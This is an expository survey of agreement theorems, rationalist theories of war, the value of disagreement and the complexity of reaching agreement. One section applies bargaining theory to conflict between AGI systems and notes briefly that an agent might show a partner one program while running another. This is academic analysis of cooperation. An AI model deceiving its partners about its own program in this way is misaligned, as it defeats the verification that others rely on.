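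In *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, Yang and Brandenburger (2026) prove an agreement theorem without partitions or a common prior. Their model specifies the probabilities an agent would have after each thing she could learn, including things she had given probability zero. Aumann excluded such surprises by assuming that every group has a positive prior probability.

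Their example shows why surprises matter. We can picture it as a crime with four suspects, A, B, C and D. Ana and Ben both start out certain that D is guilty, but the culprit is B. Ana then learns whether the culprit is one of A and D or one of B and C, while Ben learns only whether it is D. Ana learns that it was B or C and becomes certain that it was B. Ben learns that it wasn't D and becomes certain that it was C. So Ana gives "B is guilty" a probability of 1 and Ben gives it 0. Neither answer would change if C were guilty, so each is certain of the other's answer, certain that the other is certain, and so on. Their shared prior didn't determine what either should believe if D turned out to be innocent.

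In place of a common prior, Yang and Brandenburger make three requirements:

- Each agent is certain of her own probabilities.
- If an agent would be certain of something after learning some fact, the model counts it among the things that she could learn.
- The agents would have the same probabilities if they learned only the narrowest true fact that both of them could learn.

The example breaks the second requirement, because Ana becomes certain that B is guilty although she could learn at most that B or C is. When Yang and Brandenburger add such certainties to what each agent could learn, Ana and Ben can no longer be commonly certain that they disagree. But either of them could now learn "B or C", which would make Ana certain of B and Ben certain of C. The third requirement must therefore also hold after the change.

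The third requirement also rules out Lederman's first example. The only thing both those adjusters could learn is that the state is one of the six. Any probabilities for the six states that fit Ana's posteriors make the chance of fraud 1/2, and any that fit Ben's make it 1/3. Their shared prior in state 1 doesn't change this.

On the other hand, people can meet all three requirements with completely different priors. Suppose Ana starts out certain that the culprit is A or B, and Ben starts out certain that it is C or D. Both then learn that it is A or B. If Ben now considers A and B equally likely, as Ana did from the start, they agree that the probability of A's guilt is 1/2. Yang and Brandenburger don't know whether their theorem holds without the first requirement, and they have proved it only for a finite number of states.

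## Conflict between agents who agree on the facts (from 1995)

Agents who agree about every fact may still fight if their aims differ. Political scientists have studied this mainly through war. War is puzzling because fighting destroys lives and resources, so both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement ends it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what prevents rational leaders from doing that.

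Suppose countries A and B both claim a territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 0.1. A therefore expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3, so both do better than war with any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. In general, if $p$ is A's chance of winning and the costs are $c_A$ and $c_B$, the *bargaining range* for A's share runs from $p - c_A$ to $p + c_B$. Its width is the total cost of the war, so a range exists whenever fighting costs anything. The argument assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the territory as finely as they wish.

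Fearon found three explanations that could show why two sides fight instead of agreeing on a split they both prefer to war. The sides may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit themselves to a deal, or the prize may be impossible to divide. Giving both sides the same information would deal only with the first. The failure to agree isn't explained by the lack of a world government to stop countries from fighting, or by the fact that each side may expect to gain more from a war than it costs.

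### Secrets and bluffs

If A thinks it has a 90% chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 60%, A will want at least 0.8 of the territory and B at least 0.5, so no split can satisfy both. Fearon follows Harsanyi in holding that rational agents with the same information assign the same probabilities, so rational leaders can disagree like this only if they have private information. This argument assumes a common prior. Without one, the leaders could share every military secret and still both expect to win.

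In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated Japan's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its own army had improved. According to Fearon, Russia refused to compromise largely because it believed Japan wouldn't dare attack.

A country that doesn't know its opponent's strength has to decide how much risk to take. Suppose A makes a demand, which B either accepts or answers with war. A's chance of winning is 0.6 if B's army is weak and 0.3 if it is strong, and only B knows which. A weak B will let A have up to 0.7, but a strong B will let it have only 0.4. A can keep the peace by demanding 0.4. If it demands 0.7, it gets that from a weak B but has to fight a strong one, which is worth only 0.2 to A. If $q$ is the probability that B is strong, the larger demand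 gives A an average of

$$0.7(1-q) + 0.2q = 0.7 - 0.5q$$

This is more than 0.4 whenever $q$ is below 0.6, so A may rationally make a demand that leads to war. If A knew B's strength, it would demand 0.7 from a weak B and 0.4 from a strong one, and they would never fight.

B can't solve the problem by telling A that it is strong, because a weak B would say the same thing to get a better deal. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, since Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A strong country can convince others of its strength by doing something a weak one wouldn't dare to do, such as mobilizing troops, but this can bring war closer.

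### Can both sides expect to win?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) object that two rational countries would not fight merely because each expected to win. If one country is willing to fight, the other should infer that it has underestimated its opponent or overestimated itself.

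They illustrate this with a game of dice. Ana and Ben each roll a die in secret and decide whether to play. If both agree to play, the higher roll wins 1 from the lower, and each player also pays a small fee. Otherwise nothing happens. A roll of 4 looks good on its own, because it beats three of Ben's possible rolls and loses to only two. But Ben wouldn't play with a 3 or less, so if he agrees to play, Ana's 4 can at best tie. The same reasoning then rules out a 5, and two players with 6s would always tie and lose the fee. So nobody plays, just as nobody bet on the harvest in Milgrom and Stokey's example.

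Fey and Ramsay's theorem assumes that the countries have a common prior and that the war is common knowledge when it starts. It also assumes that either country can avoid war by choosing a settlement, whose terms may depend on the state of the world but not on which country asked for it.

The proof resembles Aumann's. Let $W$ be the set of states in which the countries fight. Because the war is common knowledge, $W$ consists of whole groups from each country's partition. In each of A's groups, A must expect its chance of winning to be at least its share of the settlement plus its cost of fighting. This therefore also holds on average over $W$, and the same is true for B. When we add the two conditions, the chances of winning sum to 1 and so do the shares, which gives

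$$1 \ge 1 + \text{the average total cost of war}$$

This is impossible if war costs anything.

Slantchev and Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that Fey and Ramsay's theorem depends on letting one country impose peace on the other. In their example, each country has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1 and would lose 1/4 by fighting, so war is worth 1/4 to each. The settlement gives one country 4/5 and the other 1/5. The second country would rather fight, but it can't in Fey and Ramsay's model because the first can choose the settlement for both. Neither country has any private information, so the peace has nothing to do with whether they are optimistic.

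A trader can keep things as they are by turning down a bet, but a country that wants peace has to offer terms its opponent prefers to war. Someone with a strong hand in a bet wants to look weak so that the other person will accept, whereas in a crisis both strong and weak countries want to look strong. So A can't infer from B's threat to fight what Ana inferred from Ben's willingness to play. Slantchev and Tarar defend Blainey's explanation with a model like the one in which A demands 0.7. In their model, war occurs only if A is confident that B is weak and B is in fact strong.

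Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this defence. Once B rejects the demand, A knows that B is strong, so the two countries aren't both optimistic when the war begins. A would rather offer better terms, and would use a hotline to do so if they had one. Slantchev and Tarar answer that with three or more possible levels of strength, A may still be optimistic after a refusal. They also show that if A already held 0.8 of the territory and could always prevent a war by making another offer, it would never need to concede anything. B would be stuck with 0.2 even though it expects 0.3 from fighting.

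The two sides of the debate disagree mainly about whether a country can stop a war without satisfying its opponent, and about when the optimism has to be present. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is strong. A puts its own chance of victory at 48%, while a strong B knows that A's chance is 30%. Aumann's theorem allows this difference because B's estimate isn't common knowledge. When B rejects A's demand for 0.7, A learns that B is strong, and both now put A's chance at 30%. They agree, as the theorem requires, but B's refusal has also started the war.

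With a common prior, Aumann's result rules out a war in which each side's confidence is common knowledge, so Slantchev and Tarar go too far in concluding that the result has no implications for mutual optimism as a cause of war. But it doesn't rule out a war that starts because one side was too confident when it made its demand. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, later argued that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

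### War when nothing is hidden

A *commitment problem* arises when a deal everyone prefers fails because one party would later gain by breaking it and can't bind itself to keep it. In Fearon's model of preventive war, one country is about to become stronger, and both countries know by exactly how much.

Suppose the territory produces an income of 1 every year, and both countries value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. A war costs each side 1, and the winner keeps the territory forever. A would win a war with probability 0.6 this year and 0.9 from next year on.

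If B fights now, it expects 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. If it waits until next year, it will expect 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 from a war, so A will be able to take all the income without B fighting back. The most A can give B now is the whole of this year's income, which is worth only 1, so B attacks.

| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 5 | 3 |
| B gets this year's income and A takes everything afterwards | 9 | 1 |
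| A gets 60% of the income every year | 6 | 4 |

Both countries would prefer the last row to war, and both know it. But A can't bind itself to accept 60% once it is strong enough to take everything. More information wouldn't help, because B already knows what A will do. Fearon points out that B fears the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, not a later attack.

A might avoid the war by limiting its own growth. If its chance of winning rose only to 67%, A could give B this year's income and enough of the later income to make waiting better for B than fighting. A would end up with about 7, more than the 5 it expects from a war now.

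An advantage from striking first can also make every deal unenforceable. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did, and each side's cost is again 0.1 of the prize. A will attack unless it gets at least 0.65 of the prize, and B will attack unless A gets at most 0.55. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. He thinks it is more likely to narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve.

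His third explanation is a prize that the countries can't divide, such as a throne. He finds it less convincing, because countries can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem too. In the original example, a lottery that gave A the whole territory with probability 0.6 would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both would prefer it to war. But if B lost the lottery, it would have nothing and could still expect 0.3 from fighting, so it would have a reason to fight anyway.

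Powell also gives historical reasons to doubt that shared information would prevent most wars. After a few years of civil war, the two sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. In the late 1930s, Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted. As it learned more, it became more certain that it was unwilling to meet his demands, and so more willing to fight.

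### Too many acceptable deals

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton extends Fearon's list to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's. Such systems might be better than countries at proving what they know and keeping their promises. They could let others inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor designed to carry out a treaty. This would remove some causes of conflict, but Clifton identifies two that would remain.

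The first is miscoordination. In the original example, A and B know that any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war, but A prefers 0.7 and B prefers 0.5. Suppose each must irrevocably commit to standing firm or giving way before knowing what the other has done.

| | B gives way | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | A gets 0.60, B gets 0.40 | A gets 0.55, B gets 0.45 |
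| A stands firm | A gets 0.65, B gets 0.35 | War: A gets 0.50, B gets 0.30 |

Each side does better by standing firm if it thinks the other is more likely than not to give way. If both think so, both stand firm and they fight, even though they disagree only about what each will do. Knowing how the other reasons doesn't guarantee peace. In one equilibrium, each side stands firm half the time, so they fight a quarter of the time.

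Fearon thought it far-fetched that two countries would fail to reach the outcome they both like best if coordination were their only problem. Talking should be enough in that case, but here each side has a reason to insist on a different split. They could toss a public coin to decide who gives way, and neither would then gain by ignoring the result. But they would first have to agree to use the coin, and a side that had already committed itself to standing firm couldn't agree to that.

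The ability to make binding commitments can therefore cause a war as well as prevent one. Clifton also warns that systems whose threats are more credible may make more of them. One remedy is for agents to make conditional commitments, such as committing to use another procedure to settle their demands if these turn out to be incompatible.

The other remaining cause is a preference for conflict. Suppose A and B are spiteful, and each values a loss to the other half as much as an equal gain for itself. The range of splits that both prefer to war then shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to about 0.57–0.63. If each values the other's losses as highly as its own gains, the range disappears. Clifton suggests that training could produce spite in AI systems if it rewards them for doing better than their opponents, because harming an opponent would then improve a system's relative score.

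### Disclosure to a partner who is bound to cooperate

Even when a country can prove its strength, doing so may be dangerous. In 1904, Japan would almost certainly have had to reveal its plan of attack to convince Russia that it might win. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, consider a similar case. B's army is either weak or strong, and B has a weak point in one of two places. A won't risk attacking the weak point if it has to guess where it is. B could invite inspectors to confirm that its army is strong, but they would also find the weak point. So a strong B may refuse inspections and end up in a war that proof of its strength would have prevented.

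In their solution, each agent hands its decisions to a device that can examine the other agent's device. If the other device is the agreed one, the agent reveals its information and does its part in an agreed plan. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other agent. B would show A its weak point only if A had already committed to not attacking it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this can support any achievable outcome that gives each agent, whatever its private information, at least as much as it could expect if the other did its worst. Some of these outcomes, such as a peaceful split that both sides prefer to war, are efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. An agent has no reason to switch to a different device, because it would be punished and get no more than it would have got by cooperating. In an earlier version of the theory, where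 agents could not prove their private information, the plan also had to give nobody a reason to lie. Here agents cannot lie, because they can only reveal the truth or stay silent.

A device that cooperates only with an exact match would reject a partner whose program did the same thing but was written differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also design programs that simulate each other, building on a 2019 idea from Caspar Oesterheld. In its simplest form, a program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise does whatever the other program would do when facing it. The unconditional step keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever, because one of the simulations eventually cooperates, and every program above it in the chain then cooperates too. A player who cheats can sometimes gain a little. In the version with private information,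 the gain is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{-2} - 1$ times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 2% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

The theorem proves that peaceful equilibria exist, but it doesn't specify which one the agents should choose. A and B could build devices that enforce any split in the bargaining range, so they could also use them to commit to different splits. The model also assumes that the agents have a common prior.

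A more basic objection is that an agent might show its partner one program and run another. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this, and add that a partner who can read the program may find the private information in it before any promise takes effect. They suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed box, where the copies could inspect each other and report only what their devices allow. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else.

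The box could protect B's secrets, but A would still need an independent way to check that the program it had inspected was the one controlling B's army. This may be especially hard with neural networks, because an agent's commitments may be implicit in a very large set of numbers that a separately trained system can't interpret. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 had the transparency their model requires, and present it as an ideal standard for cooperation without a trusted third party.

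## What disagreement is worth (from 2004)

Countries that disagree about who would win a war may end up fighting it, but people also value disagreement. Companies look for staff with different views, and scientists test rival hypotheses against each other. In the model of states and partitions, disagreement has limited use. If agents have a common prior and identical information, it can only show that at least one of them made a mistake. If their information differs, it is a sign that they have evidence they haven't yet shared. Once they have talked until they agree, neither can learn more from the other's opinion, even if they haven't pooled everything they know.

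People use the word "disagreement" for at least three things. Ana and Ben may have different evidence, different priors, or different methods of looking for an answer. An argument that one of these is valuable often doesn't apply to the others.

### Advisers who make different mistakes

Suppose Ana asks three advisers a yes-or-no question and follows the majority. Each adviser is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are right is

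$$0.7^3 + 3(0.7^2)(0.3) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

If the advisers always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, so Ana gains nothing by asking more than one.

The whole gain comes from the 63% of cases in which the independent advisers disagree. In those cases, the majority is right 70% of the time, while an adviser picked at random is right only 57% of the time. When the advisers all agree, Ana would have gotten the same answer from any one of them, but she can be more confident in it because independent advisers who agree are right 93% of the time.

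Independence can make up for lower accuracy. Three independent advisers who are each right 64% of the time have a majority that is right slightly more than 70% of the time, so they beat three identical advisers who are each right 70% of the time. But this works only if the advisers are better than chance. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three independent advisers is right about 35% of the time.

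This is an argument for advisers with different evidence. Suppose the three advisers all start by treating both answers as equally likely, and each sees a separate clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. If they tell each other their probabilities, they all move to the same posterior, and Ana then learns as much from one of them as from all three. If they had all seen the same clue and differed only in their priors, she would learn more from a vote about their priors than about the question. Debates between copies of one AI model raise a similar worry.

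### Disagreement as a motive to work

Ana's advisers got their clues without effort, but the adviser in *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) has to work to find evidence. He and the decision maker want the same thing but have different priors, and this is common knowledge. He can hide evidence but can't falsify it. The decision maker can't see how hard he works or pay him according to what he finds.

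Suppose Ana must estimate the cost of an insurance claim and Ben can investigate it. Both want her estimate to be accurate and measure the harm from a mistake by the square of the error. Ana expects a cost of $10,000 and Ben expects $12,000, each with a standard deviation of $2,000. If Ben's investigation succeeds, it produces a report whose error also has a standard deviation of $2,000. Each would then give equal weight to the report and their own prior expectation, so their new estimates would be only $1,000 apart.

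Without a report, Ana chooses 10, in thousands of dollars. Ben thinks this is 2 too low, which adds 4 to the squared error he expects, and his uncertainty about the cost adds another 4, for a total of 8. If Ana sees a report, Ben expects her estimate to be 1 too low, which adds 1, and his remaining uncertainty adds 2, for a total of 3. The report is therefore worth 5 to him. If he had agreed with Ana from the start, it would have been worth only 2.

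In general, let $d$ be the difference between their prior expectations, $\rho$ the weight that both give to the evidence, and $V$ and $v$ the variance of the cost before and after they see it. If Ana sees whatever Ben finds, successful research is worth

$$(V - v) + d^2 - (1-\rho)^2 d^2$$

to Ben. The part in the first brackets is the reduction in uncertainty, which is the same for every adviser. The rest is what Che and Kartik call persuasion. It grows with the disagreement, so an adviser who disagrees more works harder.

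| Ben's position | Expected squared error without a report | With a report | Value of the report to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with Ana | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Expects the cost to be 2 higher | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Expects the cost to be 2 higher, and chooses the estimate himself | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Agrees with Ana about the cost, but wants her estimate to be 2 above it | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The drawback is that Ben may hide what he finds. Suppose Ana will choose 10 if he reports nothing. If his evidence would lead her to choose 9, Ben's own estimate would be 10, so he would rather keep quiet. He would hide any evidence that would put her estimate between 8 and 10. If the evidence pointed to a lower cost than that, he would show it, because he would then think 10 was too high. Ana can work this out, so when Ben says he has found nothing, she suspects him of hiding a low figure and chooses less than 10. This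 gives him another reason to work, since he can avoid her suspicion only by finding something to show her.

Che and Kartik prove that Ana does better with an adviser who disagrees with her slightly than with one who fully agrees. When the disagreement is small enough, the adviser's extra effort helps her far more than the hidden evidence harms her.

The benefit disappears if the adviser's effort is fixed. The best adviser is then one who agrees with Ana, because he has no reason to hide anything. The benefit also disappears if Ana lets Ben make the decision, because he no longer has anyone to persuade. And it depends on a difference in priors. An adviser who agrees with Ana about the facts but wants a higher estimate doesn't expect the evidence to bring her closer to the figure he wants. He may still work harder to avoid her suspicion, but a small difference in what they want doesn't necessarily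 make her better off.

Ben works hard partly because he expects the report to give a figure of 12 on average and bring Ana's estimate closer to his. Ana expects it to give 10 on average and bring his estimate closer to hers. They can't both be right, so the extra effort may come from a mistaken belief. Hanson's theorem implies that if they shared a prior, they couldn't openly expect to move each other's estimates this way.

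Bonomi (2024), in *The Disagreement Dividend*, studies colleagues who persuade each other through the results of their work. In his main example, an optimist and a sceptic spend two periods on a new product. The optimist thinks an effort of $e$, between 0 and 1, produces a breakthrough with probability $e$. The sceptic thinks no amount of effort will produce one, so he makes no effort. The optimist is right. The sceptic will change his mind if he sees a breakthrough, because he had thought it impossible.

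Suppose an optimist who ignored the sceptic would choose an effort of 0.4 in each period. If she values her partner's breakthroughs $\beta$ times as much as her own, the chance of winning him over raises her effort in the first period to

$$0.4(1 + 0.4\beta)$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is 0.56, so the pair can expect 0.56 breakthroughs in the first period. In the second, the optimist can expect 0.4 and the sceptic 0.56 × 0.4, because he works only if she has convinced him. The total is about 1.18. Two optimists can expect 1.6 and two sceptics none, while two mixed pairs can expect about 2.37 in total, so a manager who has two of each should mix them.

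In this example, though, a sceptic and an optimist together produce more than two optimists do only if $\beta$ is above about 2.86. Even with the most favourable level of effort, $\beta$ would have to be more than 2, so each colleague would have to care more than twice as much about the other's breakthroughs as about their own.

Disagreement helps more easily when there are two approaches and each colleague believes in a different one. If both approaches in fact work and $\beta$ is 1, each colleague chooses 0.56 in the first period and 0.4 in the second. Together they make 1.92 breakthroughs on average, compared with 1.6 for two people who believe in both approaches.

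Bonomi shows that the effect reverses if each colleague gains from the other's failure, because the optimist would then prefer to leave the sceptic unconvinced. It also reverses if hard work makes it harder to tell whose view is right. He warns that even when disagreement raises output, the increase may require a lot of effort from the team.

### Different ways of searching

People can also differ in how they look for an answer. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants on a hard problem. They ask whether it should hire the 20 top scorers or 20 applicants at random, and give conditions under which the random group does better.

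In their simulation, agents search a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. An agent's method is a list of three different step lengths, each between 1 and 12, which allows 1,320 methods. An agent with the list (1, 4, 11) looks 1 point ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same with 4 points and 11 points, and repeats the list until no step leads to a higher value. In a group, each member starts where the previous one stopped, and they keep taking turns until none of them can find a higher value.

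In one run, the best agent working alone averaged 87.3 and the worst averaged 84.3. The ten best agents reached 93.2 together, but ten random agents reached 94.7. Random groups also did better on average over 50 runs:

| Group size | Longest step | Best agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

A group gets stuck only where all of its members would get stuck. The best agents tend to use similar steps and so get stuck in the same places, while the members of a random group can more often get each other unstuck. Picking agents at random also meant losing little ability, because the worst agent was only three points below the best.

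Hong and Page also proved that, with probability 1, there are group sizes for which a random group does better than an equally large group of the best agents from a larger random sample. The theorem assumes that no agent always finds the best solution, that every other solution can be improved by some agent, and that one agent is better than all the rest.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. She points out that two solutions may have the same value, so an agent can move to a different solution without improving on the old one. The theorem holds if we rule out such ties, but she shows that it is trivial with an example in which a die picks from six agents. If we roll it 50 times, the group almost certainly contains all six agents, who together always find the best solution. If we roll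 it 10,000 times and keep the 50 best agents, we almost certainly get 50 copies of the same agent, which all get stuck in the same places and so do no better than one copy. An employer can't hire 50 copies of one person, and 50 people wouldn't work like 50 copies of an algorithm.

Thompson also reproduced the simulation but credited its result to randomness instead of diversity. Hong and Page measured diversity by comparing the lists position by position. When Thompson built groups that were as diverse as possible by this measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. But the measure counts (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different even though both agents check the same three distances. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, Singer (2019) defends the diversity explanation and concludes that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. In *Diversity,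 Ability, and Democracy*, Kuehn (2017) rejects most of Thompson's objections but finds her discussion of randomness valuable.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, confirmed the simulation's result. Across 1,000 random landscapes, nine random agents averaged 94.82 and the nine best averaged 92.53, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. They also noted that some diverse groups regularly do better than random ones, which counts against Thompson's explanation.

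Grim and colleagues object to calling the best agents experts. Because the landscapes' values are random, an agent's success on one landscape doesn't predict how it will do on the next. On one landscape, all nine of the best agents used steps of 4 and 12, but none of the best agents on the next two landscapes used either. Grim and colleagues suggest that "luckiest" is a better word than "best". They then made the landscapes smoother, so that nearby points had similar values and an agent that did well on one landscape would probably do well on similar ones. Groups of these experts usually did better than more diverse groups.

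*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) proves a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity under assumptions it presents as more realistic. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes that they give no reliable evidence about when diversity beats ability. Duijf observes that researchers had studied diversity mainly in search and prediction, and had not systematically compared it with expertise in small groups that answer yes-or-no questions, as Ana's advisers do.

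The simulation does support the narrower claim that a new member's value depends on what the rest of the group can already do. An organisation that accepts this should look for people whose methods fill gaps rather than hire at random. The agents in the simulation also don't disagree in the agreement theorem's sense, since any two of them who looked at the same two points would agree about which was better. The argument is for different methods of search, and it applies even to agents with the same evidence, priors and aims.

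### Agreeing too early

Hong and Page's agents see the exact value of every point they check, so they lose nothing by sharing what they find. Scientists have to judge a method from a limited number of noisy results, and they may give up on a good method after some unlucky ones. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman argued that a research community can make this mistake more often when everyone sees every result.

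One of his examples is the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954, a large study found no bacteria in human stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for showing it was right.

In Zollman's model, each scientist uses the method that looks better to her, sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is linked to, and updates her beliefs. A small example shows the danger. Suppose everyone knows that an old treatment cures half of all patients. A new treatment cures either 60% or 40%, and three doctors each put the probability that it cures 60% at 55%. The true rate is 60%. Each doctor tries the new treatment on one patient.

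If the doctors share their results, they all go back to the old treatment when at least two of the three patients aren't cured. The chance of this is

$$0.4^3 + 3(0.6)(0.4^2) = 0.352$$

Nobody then tests the new treatment again, so no further evidence can correct the mistake. If the doctors don't share their results, each gives up only if her own patient isn't cured. The chance that all three give up after one patient is $0.4^3$, or about 6%. A doctor who carries on can later convince the others if her results reach them.

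Zollman found that communities with fewer links settled on the better method more often but took longer. Giving the scientists more extreme priors had a similar effect, because they needed more evidence to change their minds. Doing both could be harmful, since the scientists might go on disagreeing for too long. The community benefits when disagreement lasts until there is enough evidence and then ends.

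Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that fewer links help only when learning is difficult, meaning that the community is small, each scientist collects little data, and the two methods are nearly equally good. We can check this in the example by letting each doctor treat 100 patients before deciding. If the doctors share their results, the chance that they all wrongly give up falls below one in a thousand, and sharing helps any doctor who had an unlucky set of patients.

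The agreement theorem doesn't capture this problem because it takes the agents' evidence as given. In Zollman's model, the scientists' beliefs determine which evidence they collect next. His argument therefore supports either temporary differences in evidence or differences in priors, but only as a way to keep people testing both methods. If the three doctors could make a binding plan, they could agree completely and still assign one of them to test the treatment that looked worse.

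### Bets that both sides want

People who stick stubbornly to their priors may keep a useful line of research going, but they can also make bets that leave them worse off. If Ana and Ben both expect to gain from a bet because their priors differ, at least one of them must be mistaken, since one person's winnings are the other's losses.

Economists usually call a change an improvement if everyone involved prefers it, which is known as the *Pareto* criterion. Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, use a bet about a pillow to show what can go wrong. Suppose Ana is 90% sure that a pillow contains feathers, and Ben is 90% sure that it contains foam. They bet $100, and to settle the bet they must cut the pillow open and pay $25 each to replace it. Ana expects to gain

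$$0.9(100) - 0.1(100) - 25 = 55$$

dollars, and so does Ben. The Pareto criterion counts the bet as an improvement, although the two of them are certain to end up $50 poorer between them.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong propose judging an outcome by using the same probability for everyone, and repeating the test with every weighted average of the people's own probabilities. They call the outcome inefficient if it is wasteful in every test. For the pillow, this means testing every probability of feathers from 10% to 90%. Ana and Ben together lose $50 at each of these probabilities, so the bet is inefficient.

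Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting Pareto Dominance*, keep the requirement that everyone involved prefer the trade given their own beliefs. They add that there must be a single probability at which everyone would still prefer it. Ana gains from the pillow bet on average only if the probability of feathers is above 62.5%, and Ben only if it is below 37.5%. No probability satisfies both, so their wanting the bet is not a reason to approve of it.

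An insurance contract can pass this test even if the two sides disagree about the risk, because it has a purpose that doesn't depend on their disagreement. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 15% chance that he will lose a crop worth $10,000, and an insurer thinks the chance is 10%. The farmer pays $1,200 for full cover. If both thought the chance was 10%, the insurer would still expect to make $200, and a farmer who feared ruin could still want the cover.

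The two tests differ when a bet costs nothing to settle. If Ana and Ben care only about their average winnings, such a bet just moves money from one to the other, and it isn't harmful by Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong's test. If they dislike risk, it is harmful by that test, because at any shared probability both would prefer a fixed payment to the gamble. The bet fails Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's test in both cases, but failing that test doesn't mean a bet is harmful. An outsider can apply either test without knowing what is in the pillow.

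## The cost of agreement between machines and people (from 2005)

A doctor and a diagnostic program that give a patient different chances of infection have to settle on one treatment. If they share a prior and exchange estimates using Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's procedure, they will eventually agree. But the upper bound on the number of rounds grows with the number of groups in their partitions. If each knows the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions about the patient, each partition can have about a billion groups, and the bound is about two billion rounds.

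In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how much agents must communicate and compute to agree. He recalled in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015) that he had expected to prove that they must communicate a lot, but found that he was wrong.

### How many messages it takes

Suppose Ana and Ben want to estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the patient has an infection. To agree exactly, they may have to tell each other everything they know. Aaronson therefore asks only that their estimates differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$, where the probability comes from their common prior. If they take turns stating their current estimates, they get this close after at most

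$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 1/(0.05 × 0.01), or 2,000. The amount they know does not appear in the formula, so the bound is the same whether each has 30 facts about the patient or 30 million.

To see why, let $A$ be the estimate Ana has just stated and $B$ the estimate Ben moves to when he hears it. Ben now has her number as well as his own evidence. As in Hanson's theorem, his new estimate must equal hers on average, given what she said. It follows that

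$$E[B^2] - E[A^2] = E[(B-A)^2]$$

where $E$ is the average under the prior. If the two estimates still differ by more than 0.1 at least 5% of the time, the right-hand side is more than 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. So Ben's average square is higher than Ana's by more than that amount, and when he replies, hers rises above his in the same way. Estimates between 0 and 1 can't have an average square above 1, so this can happen at most 2,000 times. In his 2015 talk, Aaronson pointed out that one can use the variance instead, which can't exceed 1/4. That reduces the limit to 500.

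Instead of stating exact numbers, Ana and Ben can each say whether their estimate is well above, well below or close to the estimate of an outsider who shares their prior and has heard the conversation. The number of messages is still of order $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$, but the constant in Aaronson's proof, which he didn't try to improve, raises the limit from 2,000 to about six million.

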